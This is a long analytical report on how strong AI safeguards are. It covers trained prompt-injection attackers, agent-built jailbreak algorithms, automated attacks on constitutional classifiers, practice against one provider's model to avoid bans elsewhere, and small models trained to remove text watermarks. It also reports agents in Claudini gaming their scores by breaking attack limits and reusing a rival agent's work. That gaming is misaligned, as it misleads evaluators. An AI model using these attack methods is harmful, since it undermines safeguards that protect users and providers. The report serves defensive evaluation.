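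Averaging over human attacks understates what a coordinated team could do. The competition's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and a small number of skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. Nasr and colleagues warn against using the average competitor as a benchmark for this reason, and note that one human attempt and one automated attempt can have very different costs. GPT-Red clearly did better than a typical entrant, but the gap between 84% and 13% probably overstates its advantage over the best entrants.

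Human and AI attackers also tend to get different instructions and feedback. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that in human exercises, scoring is typically a separate step after the attack, whereas AI agents get scores that guide their next attempt. GPT-Red's tool for querying the target also returned feedback from AI judges. A fair comparison would give human and AI attackers the same feedback as well as the same number of attempts.

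OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on systems outside its training, including a vending-machine business run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a close simulation, then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item, ordering a new item and offering it cheaply, and cancelling another customer's order. The simulation gave it a considerable advantage over an attacker without one, but the result shows that GPT-Red can succeed outside benchmarks.

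In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to succeed on harder ones. If this pattern is common, a test of easy cases would show little benefit from training an attacker, even though the benefit might be large where a safeguard is strongest.

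OpenAI cautions that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. GPT-Red also had less training on images, multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks. Its results are mainly evidence about prompt injection and shouldn't replace a test of a chatbot's refusals.

There is little good evidence on how often humans find different kinds of attack. The experts in *AI Security Leaderboard* found no weaknesses that random search missed, but they were limited to the same techniques, so they had little opportunity to be original. Chouldechova and colleagues still consider manual red teaming critical for finding new kinds of attack.

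### GPT-5.6's success rate below 4%

Once GPT-Red was trained, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI then ran GPT-Red against the new model on the competition scenarios, and the average success rate was below 4%. OpenAI had switched off its system-level defences for this test, so it expects real attackers to succeed less often against the deployed product.

The 4% is an average over attempts, not the share of scenarios in which some attempt succeeds. That share could be many times higher, or only slightly higher if GPT-Red's successes came from a few easy scenarios. Either way, subtracting the 4% from GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1 wouldn't correctly measure the improvement.

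A bigger problem is that GPT-5.6 was trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so it may resist new GPT-Red attacks without being robust to other attackers. OpenAI partly dealt with this by training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and keeping the stronger half for testing. It also held out some datasets and all agentic coding tasks from training.

GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks across these held-out tests. Some errors came from noisy labels and ambiguous tasks, and OpenAI had deliberately chosen hard attacks. Even so, these results are much less reassuring than the figure below 4%. They are probably a better guide to what happens when an attacker finds something the training did not cover, although most of the held-out attacks came from GPT-Red.

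The attacker was also older than the target. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and finished training before GPT-5.6 was trained on its attacks, so it could not adapt to the resulting defenses. As the Gemini results showed, a target that older attackers never beat can still be beaten by one built on a newer model. A stronger test of GPT-5.6 would start a new attacker from GPT-5.6 and train it against the finished model.

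GPT-Red had query access and could revise its attacks, which made it a much harder test than a static one. The improvement is good evidence that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that it would resist an attacker that learns after GPT-5.6 is released.

### A small attacker trained against GPT-5.6

Researchers outside OpenAI soon built such an attacker. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model with only 4 billion parameters to write prompt injections against Luna and Terra, two versions of GPT-5.6. They had only black-box access to these models through the public service.

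Their main difficulty was that the attacker began by failing every time. Reinforcement learning compares successful and unsuccessful attempts, so it can't improve an attacker that never succeeds. If each attempt on a task succeeds with probability $s$, the chance that a group of $K$ independent attempts contains both a success and a failure is

$$1 - (1-s)^K - s^K.$$

An attacker with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success per attempt has about a 0.01% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If its chance per attempt is 5%, that rises to about 40%. Yin and colleagues therefore trained the attacker on a sequence of increasingly resistant targets, each of which it could already beat occasionally. When they left out one intermediate target, the final success rate against Terra within ten attempts fell from 45.0% to 1.6%.

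The finished attacker also worked on models it had never trained against:

| Target | Trained against it? | Average success per attempt | Success within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 71.4% | 95.4% |

Two earlier training methods scored 0% against both versions of GPT-5.6. An evaluator who used either method could have reported that the models withstood a trained, adaptive attacker, even though the attacker had never made enough progress to learn anything.

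These results don't directly contradict OpenAI's figure, because the benchmark was different, the target models used a medium level of reasoning, and the attacker did not train against Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6. But if OpenAI gave Luna and Terra similar robustness training, resistance to GPT-Red did not carry over well to a different attacker, even a very small one.

The attacker's size also shows that general capability can matter little once someone has trained a model for the task. Without that training, the same model never succeeded against GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.6 Flash or DeepSeek V4 Flash.

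Training an attacker takes many queries, which gives a provider a chance to notice and close the account. The transfer results suggest that someone could get around this by training the attacker mostly on another company's model. When Yin and colleagues continued the training against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, success within ten attempts rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. Without further training, the resulting attacker succeeded 73.9% of the time against the newer Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had reported was more resistant.

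Practising on a robust model may be especially useful to attackers. In the human competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus.

### Claudini and automated attack research

AI can also improve the methods attackers use to search for attacks. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents a library of 33 published attack methods, their past results and a program for testing new methods with a fixed amount of computation. An agent proposed an algorithm, wrote the code, ran it, looked at the result and tried again. People could step in if the agent got stuck or started to cheat.

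The resulting algorithms are gradient attacks, so they need white-box access. An attacker has that with an open-weight model but not with an ordinary chatbot service, so the success rates below don't apply to closed systems.

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight classifier from OpenAI that judges whether messages are safe. The agents developed their algorithms on one harmful request, and the researchers tested the algorithms on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best agent-devised algorithm succeeded on 32 of the 40 requests (80%), compared with 19 (47.5%) for the best published method. A second, independent run produced a quite different algorithm that succeeded on 75%.

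An attack counted as successful if the classifier wrongly labeled a request as safe. An attacker would still need a useful answer from the assistant behind the classifier. Each attack could use up to $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations, which would take about 17 minutes on a GPU that sustains $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, that is less than a dollar, excluding the cost of developing the algorithm.

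The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained to resist prompt injection and which Nasr and colleagues had also attacked. The agents developed algorithms on three smaller, unrelated models, using the artificial task of making a model output random words or word fragments. The best algorithms then succeeded on all 50 prompt injections against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best published method after automatic tuning. The algorithms carried over to the new model, but each still needed white-box access to it to produce an attack.

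These figures are higher than those in the March version of the paper, by Panfilov, Romov and colleagues:

| Target and method | March version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, best published method | 10% or less | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, best agent-devised method | 40% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, best published method | 56% | 82% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, best agent-devised method | 100% | 100% |

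The published methods improved too, so the rise doesn't show that the agents became twice as good at research. On the first target, the ratio of the agents' success rate to that of the published methods fell from at least four to about 1.7. On the second, the agents' lead fell from 44 percentage points to 18. The agents did better in both versions, but the size of their advantage depends a lot on how well researchers run the published methods.

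Most of the agents' progress came from combining and tuning published methods. With the full library, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced its error on the artificial task to 0.12. When it started with only one published method and internet access, the error stayed at 2.12. An attacker with a capable coding agent and a good collection of earlier work may therefore be much more dangerous than one with the agent alone. A threat model that specifies only the assisting model would miss this difference.

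The assisting model could also be open-weight. Kimi K2.6 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the artificial task, with errors of 0.24 and 0.26 on new examples, but GLM-5.1, also open-weight, did worse than ordinary automatic tuning. Because open-weight models can differ this much, "an attacker with an open-weight coding agent" is too vague a description for an evaluation.

The agents sometimes improved their scores without improving the attack. After running out of legitimate ideas, Claude exceeded the permitted attack length and searched for random starting points that happened to score well. This lowered its error on the training example but didn't help on new ones. In another run, a GPT-5.5 agent found a rival agent's work on the same computers and tried to build on it. Evaluators who use automated researchers need separate test cases and some human supervision, or they may mistake cheating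 for a stronger attack.

*Claudini* argues that surviving attacks from automated researchers should be the minimum requirement for a credible claim of robustness. This is reasonable for defences whose weights are public, since real attackers could run the same process. For a closed system, a white-box attack can reveal weaknesses, but the evaluator should report it separately from what an outsider could achieve. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes an automated attacker that uses scored responses instead of gradients, in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrites a jailbreak program and keeps the changes that improve its score.

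### People with and without AI help

There seems to be no published controlled trial comparing how well people with and without AI help defeat the same safeguard. OpenAI compared human attackers to AI attackers, but not to humans with AI help. It is therefore hard to say how much a frontier model helps a novice or an experienced jailbreaker.

The closest study is probably *PersonaTeaming* (2026), in which 11 professionals tested AI systems unaided and then with two kinds of AI support. It examined how participants worked and what they thought of the tools, but did not include a controlled comparison of attack success. Because everyone worked unaided first, any later improvement could have come partly from practice.

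Evidence from related tasks suggests that AI could help attackers a great deal. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a benchmark of 70 black-box challenges in attacking AI systems. Frontier models solved up to 61% of them and were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators on difficult challenges. But an AI agent working alone is a different attacker from a person with an AI assistant, and an attacker that is fast on set challenges may not be good at finding new weaknesses.

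People seem willing to hand over much of the work to AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 participants in a live hacking contest and found that teams gave the AI larger tasks as the contest went on. In a long red-teaming exercise, the model's share of the work could therefore change between the first day and the last.

A person with a model can also do worse than the model alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI help outperformed those without it, but on many benchmarks they did worse than the AI models alone. If the same happens in red teaming, giving human testers a frontier model would not be enough to measure what an attacker could do with it. A trial would need at least three groups (people alone, people with the model, and the model alone), all with the same access to the target and attack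 budget.

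## What a failed attack proves about a content classifier

The published evidence that a content classifier works is usually that people tried to get past it and couldn't. That is weak evidence if the same people would probably have failed against a flawed classifier too. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, is a way to calculate how weak the evidence is.

### How far a failure should move the estimate

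Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a classifier has a serious flaw. A red team that finds 90% of such flaws attacks the classifier and fails. Out of 100 classifiers like this one, 50 have a flaw, and the team misses it in 5 of them. The team also fails against the 50 that have no flaw. So 5 of its 55 failures involve a flawed classifier, and the probability of a flaw falls from 50% to about 9%.

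If 50 of 100 classifiers have a flaw, a team that finds such flaws only 20% of the time will miss 40 of them. It will also fail against the 50 classifiers without a flaw, so 40 of its 90 failures will involve a flawed classifier. A failed attack by this team therefore lowers the evaluator's estimate of the chance of a flaw only from 50% to 44%.

In general, if $p$ is the probability of a flaw before the test and $d$ is the chance that the team finds a flaw that exists, then

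$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{team fails}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

| Probability of a flaw before the test | After a team with $d$ = 90% fails | After a team with $d$ = 20% fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 8% |
| 50% | 9% | 44% |
| 80% | 29% | 76% |

For AI safeguards, the bottom row is probably the most realistic. Over two years, the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) jailbroke every model it tested, according to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*.

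Ten independent failures by the weaker team would be about as informative as one failure by the stronger team, because $0.8^{10}$ is roughly 0.1. But red teams that use similar methods tend to miss the same flaws. If people can find half of all serious flaws and only automated search can find the other half, a human team that catches 90% of the flaws within its reach has an overall $d$ of 45%. Its failure lowers a 50% chance of a flaw to 35%. With unlimited time, the team would catch every flaw that people can find, but its failure would still leave a 33% chance of a flaw.

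In practice, nobody knows $d$. A developer could estimate it by planting known flaws in a copy of the classifier and counting how many the red team finds. The developer would need to update the estimate regularly, since the capability-gap results suggest that a fixed red team finds less as its targets improve.

### Thousands of hours against Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a good test case because many people spent a long time attacking them. In the original 2025 work, red-teamers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak.

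*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) describes a separate exercise that involved about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chat interactions. In seven days, four participants got harmful answers to all eight target questions, but only one found a fully universal jailbreak. The others presumably needed different attacks for different questions.

Someone found a serious flaw in the classifiers during the exercise. The 3,700 hours that people often cite are still a sign of strength, but after that discovery they could only indicate how hard such flaws were to find.

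### An automated attack that cost $330

In February 2026, Davies and colleagues, most of them at AISI, published an automated attack that succeeded against two deployed systems: the Constitutional Classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attacker learned only whether the classifier blocked each query, which is the least informative kind of black-box access.

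| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $330 | $210 |
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Average score | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Average score with basic elicitation | 68% | Not given |
| Best score in 50 tries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Best score with basic elicitation | 80.4% | Not given |

These scores measure how many specific technical details the answers contained, not how often the attack succeeded. The questions were difficult ones about biological misuse that were not used to develop the attack. Without the attack, the scores were 0%. The averages leave out empty replies, so they overstate what a typical query would have returned. The two systems were also tested on different questions, so it is unsafe to conclude that Anthropic's classifiers were stronger.

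The attack produced universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic confirmed that the one against its classifiers would have met the standard in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. Anthropic knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had succeeded against these classifiers. However, only the part of the attack that targeted the classifiers was automated. The researchers got past the assistants' own refusals with a simple jailbreak that people had already found.

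### What the hours measured

A total of 3,700 hours includes the time of everyone who took part, whether or not they had any chance of succeeding. A hundred more hours from beginners would increase the total without making the test much harder. The total measures how quickly one group found a universal jailbreak under one set of rules.

The figure is much lower when it counts only the people who succeeded. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic had red-teamers attack a version of the earlier design, with separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. They found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Each took an average of 27 self-reported hours to find. This version was not identical to the one in the 3,700-hour exercise, and the standard for success may have differed too. Still, it could be fair to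 say that roughly the same design survived thousands of hours of attacks and that a skilled person can break it in four working days.

The automated attack probably succeeded because of how it could use the replies, not because it sent more queries. The red-teamers who attacked the earlier design sent 695,000 queries, slightly more than the automated attack needed. But a person learns little from seeing the same block message hundreds of times, while a program can use hundreds of thousands of such replies.

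Human hours therefore mainly raised the chance of finding the flaws that people are good at finding. In the example, unlimited human effort still left a 33% chance of a flaw. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) had already warned that a time-limited human exercise could severely overestimate a system's security, though they thought it might be a good guide to attacks of low to medium sophistication.

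The automated attack also took a lot of human effort, but at a different stage. AISI's researchers spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading AI company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. The $330 covers only running the finished method. An attacker who had to invent it would have spent far more.

### Flags and bans

The defenders reply that the test left out part of the defence. The attack set off many flags, and AISI ran it on accounts exempt from bans. On ordinary accounts, repeated flags would probably have led to a ban. Constitutional Classifiers were also meant to stop less skilled attackers, who have smaller query budgets and would struggle to implement such a method.

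A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why this reply is strong. If one query in ten sets off a flag and the provider closes an account after five flags, 660,000 queries would use up 13,200 accounts. At $2 per account, the cost of the attack would rise from $330 to about $26,700. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, who has $30,000, could barely afford this, but opening that many accounts without the provider noticing a pattern would be much harder.

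Bans are less effective against someone who copies a finished universal jailbreak, because a copier might trigger few flags or none. Once the provider knows about that jailbreak, it can block it. But AISI cautions that the method is not a single weakness that a developer can patch, and that better classifiers alone may not stop it.

AISI recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one separately. Anthropic and OpenAI reproduced the attack before publication and developed measures against it. The most direct way to test the defenders' reply would be to repeat the attack on ordinary accounts with the provider's monitoring on, and report how far it got and how many accounts it used.

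### The successor classifiers

Anthropic published the successor to its earlier classifiers in January 2026, a month before the AISI attack. Further testing had shown that the earlier classifiers missed two broad kinds of attack, partly because they evaluated questions and answers separately. The new system evaluates them together. A first check that needs little compute uses the assistant's internal states to screen all traffic, then passes anything suspicious to a stronger set of classifiers.

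According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the original. It refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic, down from 0.38%, so any gain in robustness did not come from refusing more harmless queries.

Anthropic tested four designs with human red-teamers. It counted a flaw as high-risk if a single attack drew out answers to more than five of the eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

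| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, inputs and outputs judged separately | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Final system, also using internal states | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

The same kind of red team found 20 high-risk flaws in the three other designs, so its $d$ can't be close to zero for flaws of that type. A lone report of failure doesn't provide this evidence.

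The numbers are small, however. If the final system were as weak as the earlier design, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing at most one. If it were only as good as the single classifier, that chance would be about 48%. Both percentages treat discoveries as independent, which makes them look more precise than they are. The results therefore give moderate evidence that the final system improves on the earlier design, and almost no evidence that it is more robust than the two designs in between. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounty rules between some of the exercises.

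In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack on the final system got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. The two-stage version had passed the same test in the bounty programme, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. This clearly shows that the bounty result depended on who was attacking. The 1,700 hours of testing don't rule out that another group could find a universal jailbreak for the final system too.

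Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers less useful. Anthropic measured this with two attacks on the earlier design, using very hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of them correctly without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a better attack might reduce accuracy very little.

### The layered pipeline that scored 0%

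McKenzie and colleagues built an open-source pipeline similar in structure to Anthropic's original one, with separate classifiers before and after a 14-billion-parameter assistant. They tried three ordinary jailbreak attacks, none designed for layered defences. On a set of requests with no plausible innocent purpose, the attack success rate against their best pipeline was 0%, even though the strongest attack had 40 tries at each request.

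A new attack tailored to the layered design succeeded on 71% of the same requests with black-box access. When the attackers developed their attack on a similar pipeline of their own, without any prior contact with the target, it succeeded on 33%.

All three attacks were designed for an unprotected model, so they were likely to fail for the same reason and should not count as three separate pieces of evidence for the pipeline. Even together, they were weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who took the classifiers into account. The detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025 had looked safe for a similar reason.

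The tailored attack did worse than the best ordinary attack when tested on the assistant alone. A red team that chose its methods by testing them on an unprotected model would therefore have discarded the tailored attack, even though it was the important one.

The 71% is not a good estimate for commercial systems, which use larger classifiers. The attacker could also tell which layer had blocked a request. Claude Opus 4's public service revealed this at the time, but a provider could hide it. But the pipeline failed even though the researchers had set the classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless queries, far more than would be acceptable in most real services.

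### The practice network

A computer security result from late 2026 shows how quickly a series of failed attacks can lose its value as evidence. AISI tests models' hacking ability on simulated company networks. Its hardest network, Zero Energy, took five months to build with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike earlier networks, this one had no deliberate weak route for models to find.

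OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for a lot longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

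More runs with GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have revealed little about the network's security, because every run has the same model's limits. But AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompting, so its failures don't show the limit of what it can do.

The human experts and the AI did different work, so this was not a contest that the AI won. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the people spent their five months building the network, while the model's fastest run spent about five hours attacking it. A design review also differs from an attack. Reviewers check whether a plan follows good practice, but a network that follows good practice can still have a route through it that nobody has thought of.

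*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and one of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The result shows that the network had a route to full control, which the older model's failures had given no reason to expect, but it doesn't show that the models could break into a well-defended company.

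### Instructions to the red team

A capable red team can also miss a flaw because its instructions didn't direct it to look there. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated, and found that their instructions varied along 13 dimensions. Some red teams were told only to make the model misbehave, while others received detailed categories of harm with criteria for each.

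The researchers then tested the effect of how the attacker's instructions were worded. They took five sets of instructions from real human exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same attacking model followed each version against the same five targets, for 22,500 attacks in all.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
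|---|---|
| With worked examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

Changing the kind of harm in the instructions typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for changing the target model. So a developer could alter a test's result nearly as much by asking about a different harm as by testing a different model.

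The effect of naming a specific harm also depended on the target. Attacks on GLM-5.2, the largest of the five, succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned only physical harm in general, but 5.3% of the time when they named one severe physical harm, apparently because that wording triggered the model's refusals. An evaluator who used only the specific instructions would have thought the model considerably safer.

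The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence about the kind of harm. Those features varied only between the five original sets, so some other difference between the sets could explain the gap. The attackers were models, and people might respond to instructions quite differently. But the main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a frontier model as the attacker.

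Anthropic deliberately asked its red-teamers only for universal jailbreaks that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That fits Anthropic's main concern, since a universal jailbreak could help someone through many steps of a dangerous project. But the count of high-risk flaws leaves out any attack that gets answers to five or fewer of the questions, and participants had little reason to look for one. An attacker who needs only one answer could succeed with a flaw that would not appear in Anthropic's table.

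## How strong an attacker a watermark must survive

Someone removing a watermark already has the model's answer and only wants to hide its source. They can edit the text on their own computer, where the provider can't count their attempts or close their account. Flags and bans therefore offer almost no protection against removal, though they strengthen a content classifier considerably. The attacker's success depends mostly on how well they or their models can rewrite text.

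### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at many points several tokens would do equally well. A watermark exploits this freedom. In KGW, a widely studied scheme, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which part of the vocabulary counts as "green" at each position, and the model slightly favours green tokens. A detector with the key counts the green tokens and tests whether there are more than expected by chance.

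Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each position. An ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A watermarked text with 140 green tokens is 5.7 standard deviations above the average. If the detector flags texts more than 3.1 standard deviations above the average, it will wrongly flag about one ordinary text in 1,000. An attacker who rewrites the watermarked text until only 120 tokens are green brings it down to 2.8 standard deviations above the average, so the detector misses it.

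In a 1,500-token text, the same 60% share of green tokens would be 7.7 standard deviations above the average, so the detector would easily detect the watermark. Removal rates for short and long texts are therefore not comparable.

An attacker can always beat the detector by turning the text into gibberish, so a definition of robustness has to include quality. Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2025), in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, call a watermark $(\epsilon,\delta)$-robust against a rewriting method $A$ if

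$$\Pr_{y \leftarrow A(x)}\bigl[\,y \text{ passes as unmarked and } Q(x,y) > \delta\,\bigr] < \epsilon.$$

Here $x$ is the watermarked text, $y$ is the rewritten version and $Q$ measures how much of the original quality $y$ keeps. In a robust scheme, an attacker who removes the mark nearly always makes the text noticeably worse.

### Why the attacker has to be the weaker writer

A person who can write equally good text unaided could defeat any watermark by writing their own text, but it would be odd to count that as a failure of the watermark. Diaa and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker's own model writes worse text than the provider's, since otherwise the attacker would not need the provider's model. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *Sandcastles in the Storm*.

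Unlike other safeguards, a watermark has an upper limit on the attacker it must survive. The threat model excludes anyone who writes as well as the target, so the capability gap, at least in writing, is negative by definition. Evaluators of a content classifier, by contrast, can always consider a stronger attacker.

The limit depends on how good the text has to be. An open-weight model without a watermark can probably write a passable school essay, so a watermark on a frontier model does little to catch a student who would settle for that. The watermark may still catch students who use the best-known chatbot for convenience.

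The limit doesn't apply to forgery, because someone who wants to blame a provider for text its model didn't write needs the provider's watermark, no matter how well they can write.

To test whether a watermark survives removal attempts, the evaluator has to find out whether a weaker writer can rewrite good text without making it noticeably worse. This seems plausible, because editing a good essay usually takes less ability than writing one.

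### The impossibility argument

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that an attacker with a weaker model can remove any watermark. They distinguish weak watermarks, which only have to resist a specified set of changes, from strong ones, which have to resist every attacker with limited computing power who wants to preserve the output's quality. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker has two abilities.

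One premise is that the attacker can tell whether a changed text is still as good an answer to the prompt as the original. Zhang and colleagues defend this premise by arguing that checking work is generally easier than producing it. An attacker could even use the watermarked model to judge the changed text.

The attacker also needs to be able to make small random changes that sometimes preserve quality. Most changes can fail, because the attacker can discard the bad ones. But a long series of successful changes must be able to lead from any good answer to any other. After a feasible number of steps, the result must also no longer depend on the starting answer, a property mathematicians call "mixing".

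An attacker who can both change the text and judge its quality can keep changing it, while making sure it remains a good answer, until it no longer depends on the original. Neither the changes nor the quality judgements depend on the secret key, so the final text is no more likely to carry the mark than text written without the watermarked model. A usable detector rarely flags such text. If its false-positive rate is $\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$, the attacker succeeds with probability close to $1-\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$.

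With a false-positive rate of 10%, that would be 90%. The simplest version of the theorem guarantees only half that, 45%, because it covers only starting texts of at least median quality.

The attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning, which makes the task easier than paraphrasing. A different essay that would earn the same grade is enough. But the theorem is less useful to an attacker who needs to keep particular facts or arguments.

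When a prompt has only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations, an attacker can't change the answer without spoiling it. Zhang and colleagues argue that the provider couldn't hide a watermark in such an answer either, because the model would have no choice of words.

They also tried the attack on news articles by Llama 2 7B. The average KGW score fell from 6.2 standard deviations to 1.6, and the judge, GPT-4, preferred the originals only slightly. As a control, they had the attacker's rewriting model write 40 articles on its own. GPT-4 strongly preferred the Llama 2 version every time, so the rewriting model was the weaker writer.

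But the attack also used GPT-3.5 for a final quality check, and GPT-3.5 could probably have written the articles itself. The experiment therefore doesn't quite show that an attacker with only weak models would succeed. The average of 1.6 was also just under the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, so many individual texts may still have been detectable.

### Whether weak attackers meet the premises

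Harel-Canada and colleagues tested both premises and found that neither held well. To test mixing, they applied up to 1,000 small edits or 100 full rewrites to a text, then asked language models which of two starting texts it had come from. At least one of the models answered correctly in every one of 4,555 tests, so the texts still carried traces of their origin.

They then compared automated judges with human opinions of 795 edited texts. The best judge scored 77.4% on F1, which penalises both false approvals and false rejections. Its errors would add up over a long series of edits.

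Across three watermarks and seven kinds of edit, the attacks removed the mark 26% of the time. Volunteers who reviewed a sample of the successes thought only about 40% of the texts had kept their quality, which lowers the success rate to about 10%. The attacks were also slow. One kind of edit took 213 seconds per step, or nearly six hours for the full 100 steps on a single text.

This is a strong reply to the particular attack but a weaker defence of watermarks in general. The theorem requires complete mixing, which is enough to remove a watermark but more than a practical attacker needs. A rewritten essay can lose the pattern of word choices that the detector looks for and still be recognisably the same essay.

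The finding about judges may not last either. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better judges could make the attack viable. A weak attacker can use a better judge once one is available, so this premise becomes easier to meet as AI assistance improves.

### Small models trained to remove watermarks

Practical attackers can avoid the long series of edits by training a model to remove the mark in a single rewrite. Diaa and colleagues gave their attacker the watermarking algorithm but not the key, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. The attacker had no access to the detector and had never seen the provider's watermarked text. Because it knew the algorithm, it could train its model on text it had watermarked with its own keys.

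Training took less than seven GPU hours and cost under $10. The resulting models, with at most 7 billion parameters, evaded all four main schemes more than 96% of the time when detectors were set to a 1% false-positive rate.

Results for one of the schemes, on text from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, show how much the choice of attacker matters:

| Attacker | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| Word swaps, synonyms or contractions | Under 20% |
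| Llama 2 7B, untrained | 61.8% |
| GPT-3.5, untrained | 86.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on a different watermark | 90.9% to 97.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on this watermark | 97.3% |

An evaluator who tested only word swaps could have called this watermark robust. The table also suggests that keeping the algorithm secret would have helped the provider very little, since training an attack on the wrong watermark worked almost as well as training it on the right one. Diaa and colleagues think this is because all the schemes hide their signal in individual tokens.

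The main weakness of these results is the measure of quality. An 8-billion-parameter model graded the rewritten texts, and the tests by Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest that such judges miss some of the damage. A second automated judge gave consistent results, but the success rate might have been lower with human reviewers.

In *RLCracker*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker 100 samples of watermarked text, each about 500 tokens long. The attacker didn't need to know the watermarking algorithm. Training the attacker's model by reinforcement learning took about two GPU hours for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and six for one with 4 billion. They counted an attack as successful if the rewritten text escaped detection and scored as close in meaning to the original on an automated measure.

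Their best-known result comes from a 3-billion-parameter model attacking a scheme called Unigram. The table compares that model before and after training with GPT-4o, a much more capable model that had no special training:

| Watermark and text length | 3B model, untrained | 3B model, trained | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram, 1,500 tokens | 3.5% | 98.5% | 6.75% |
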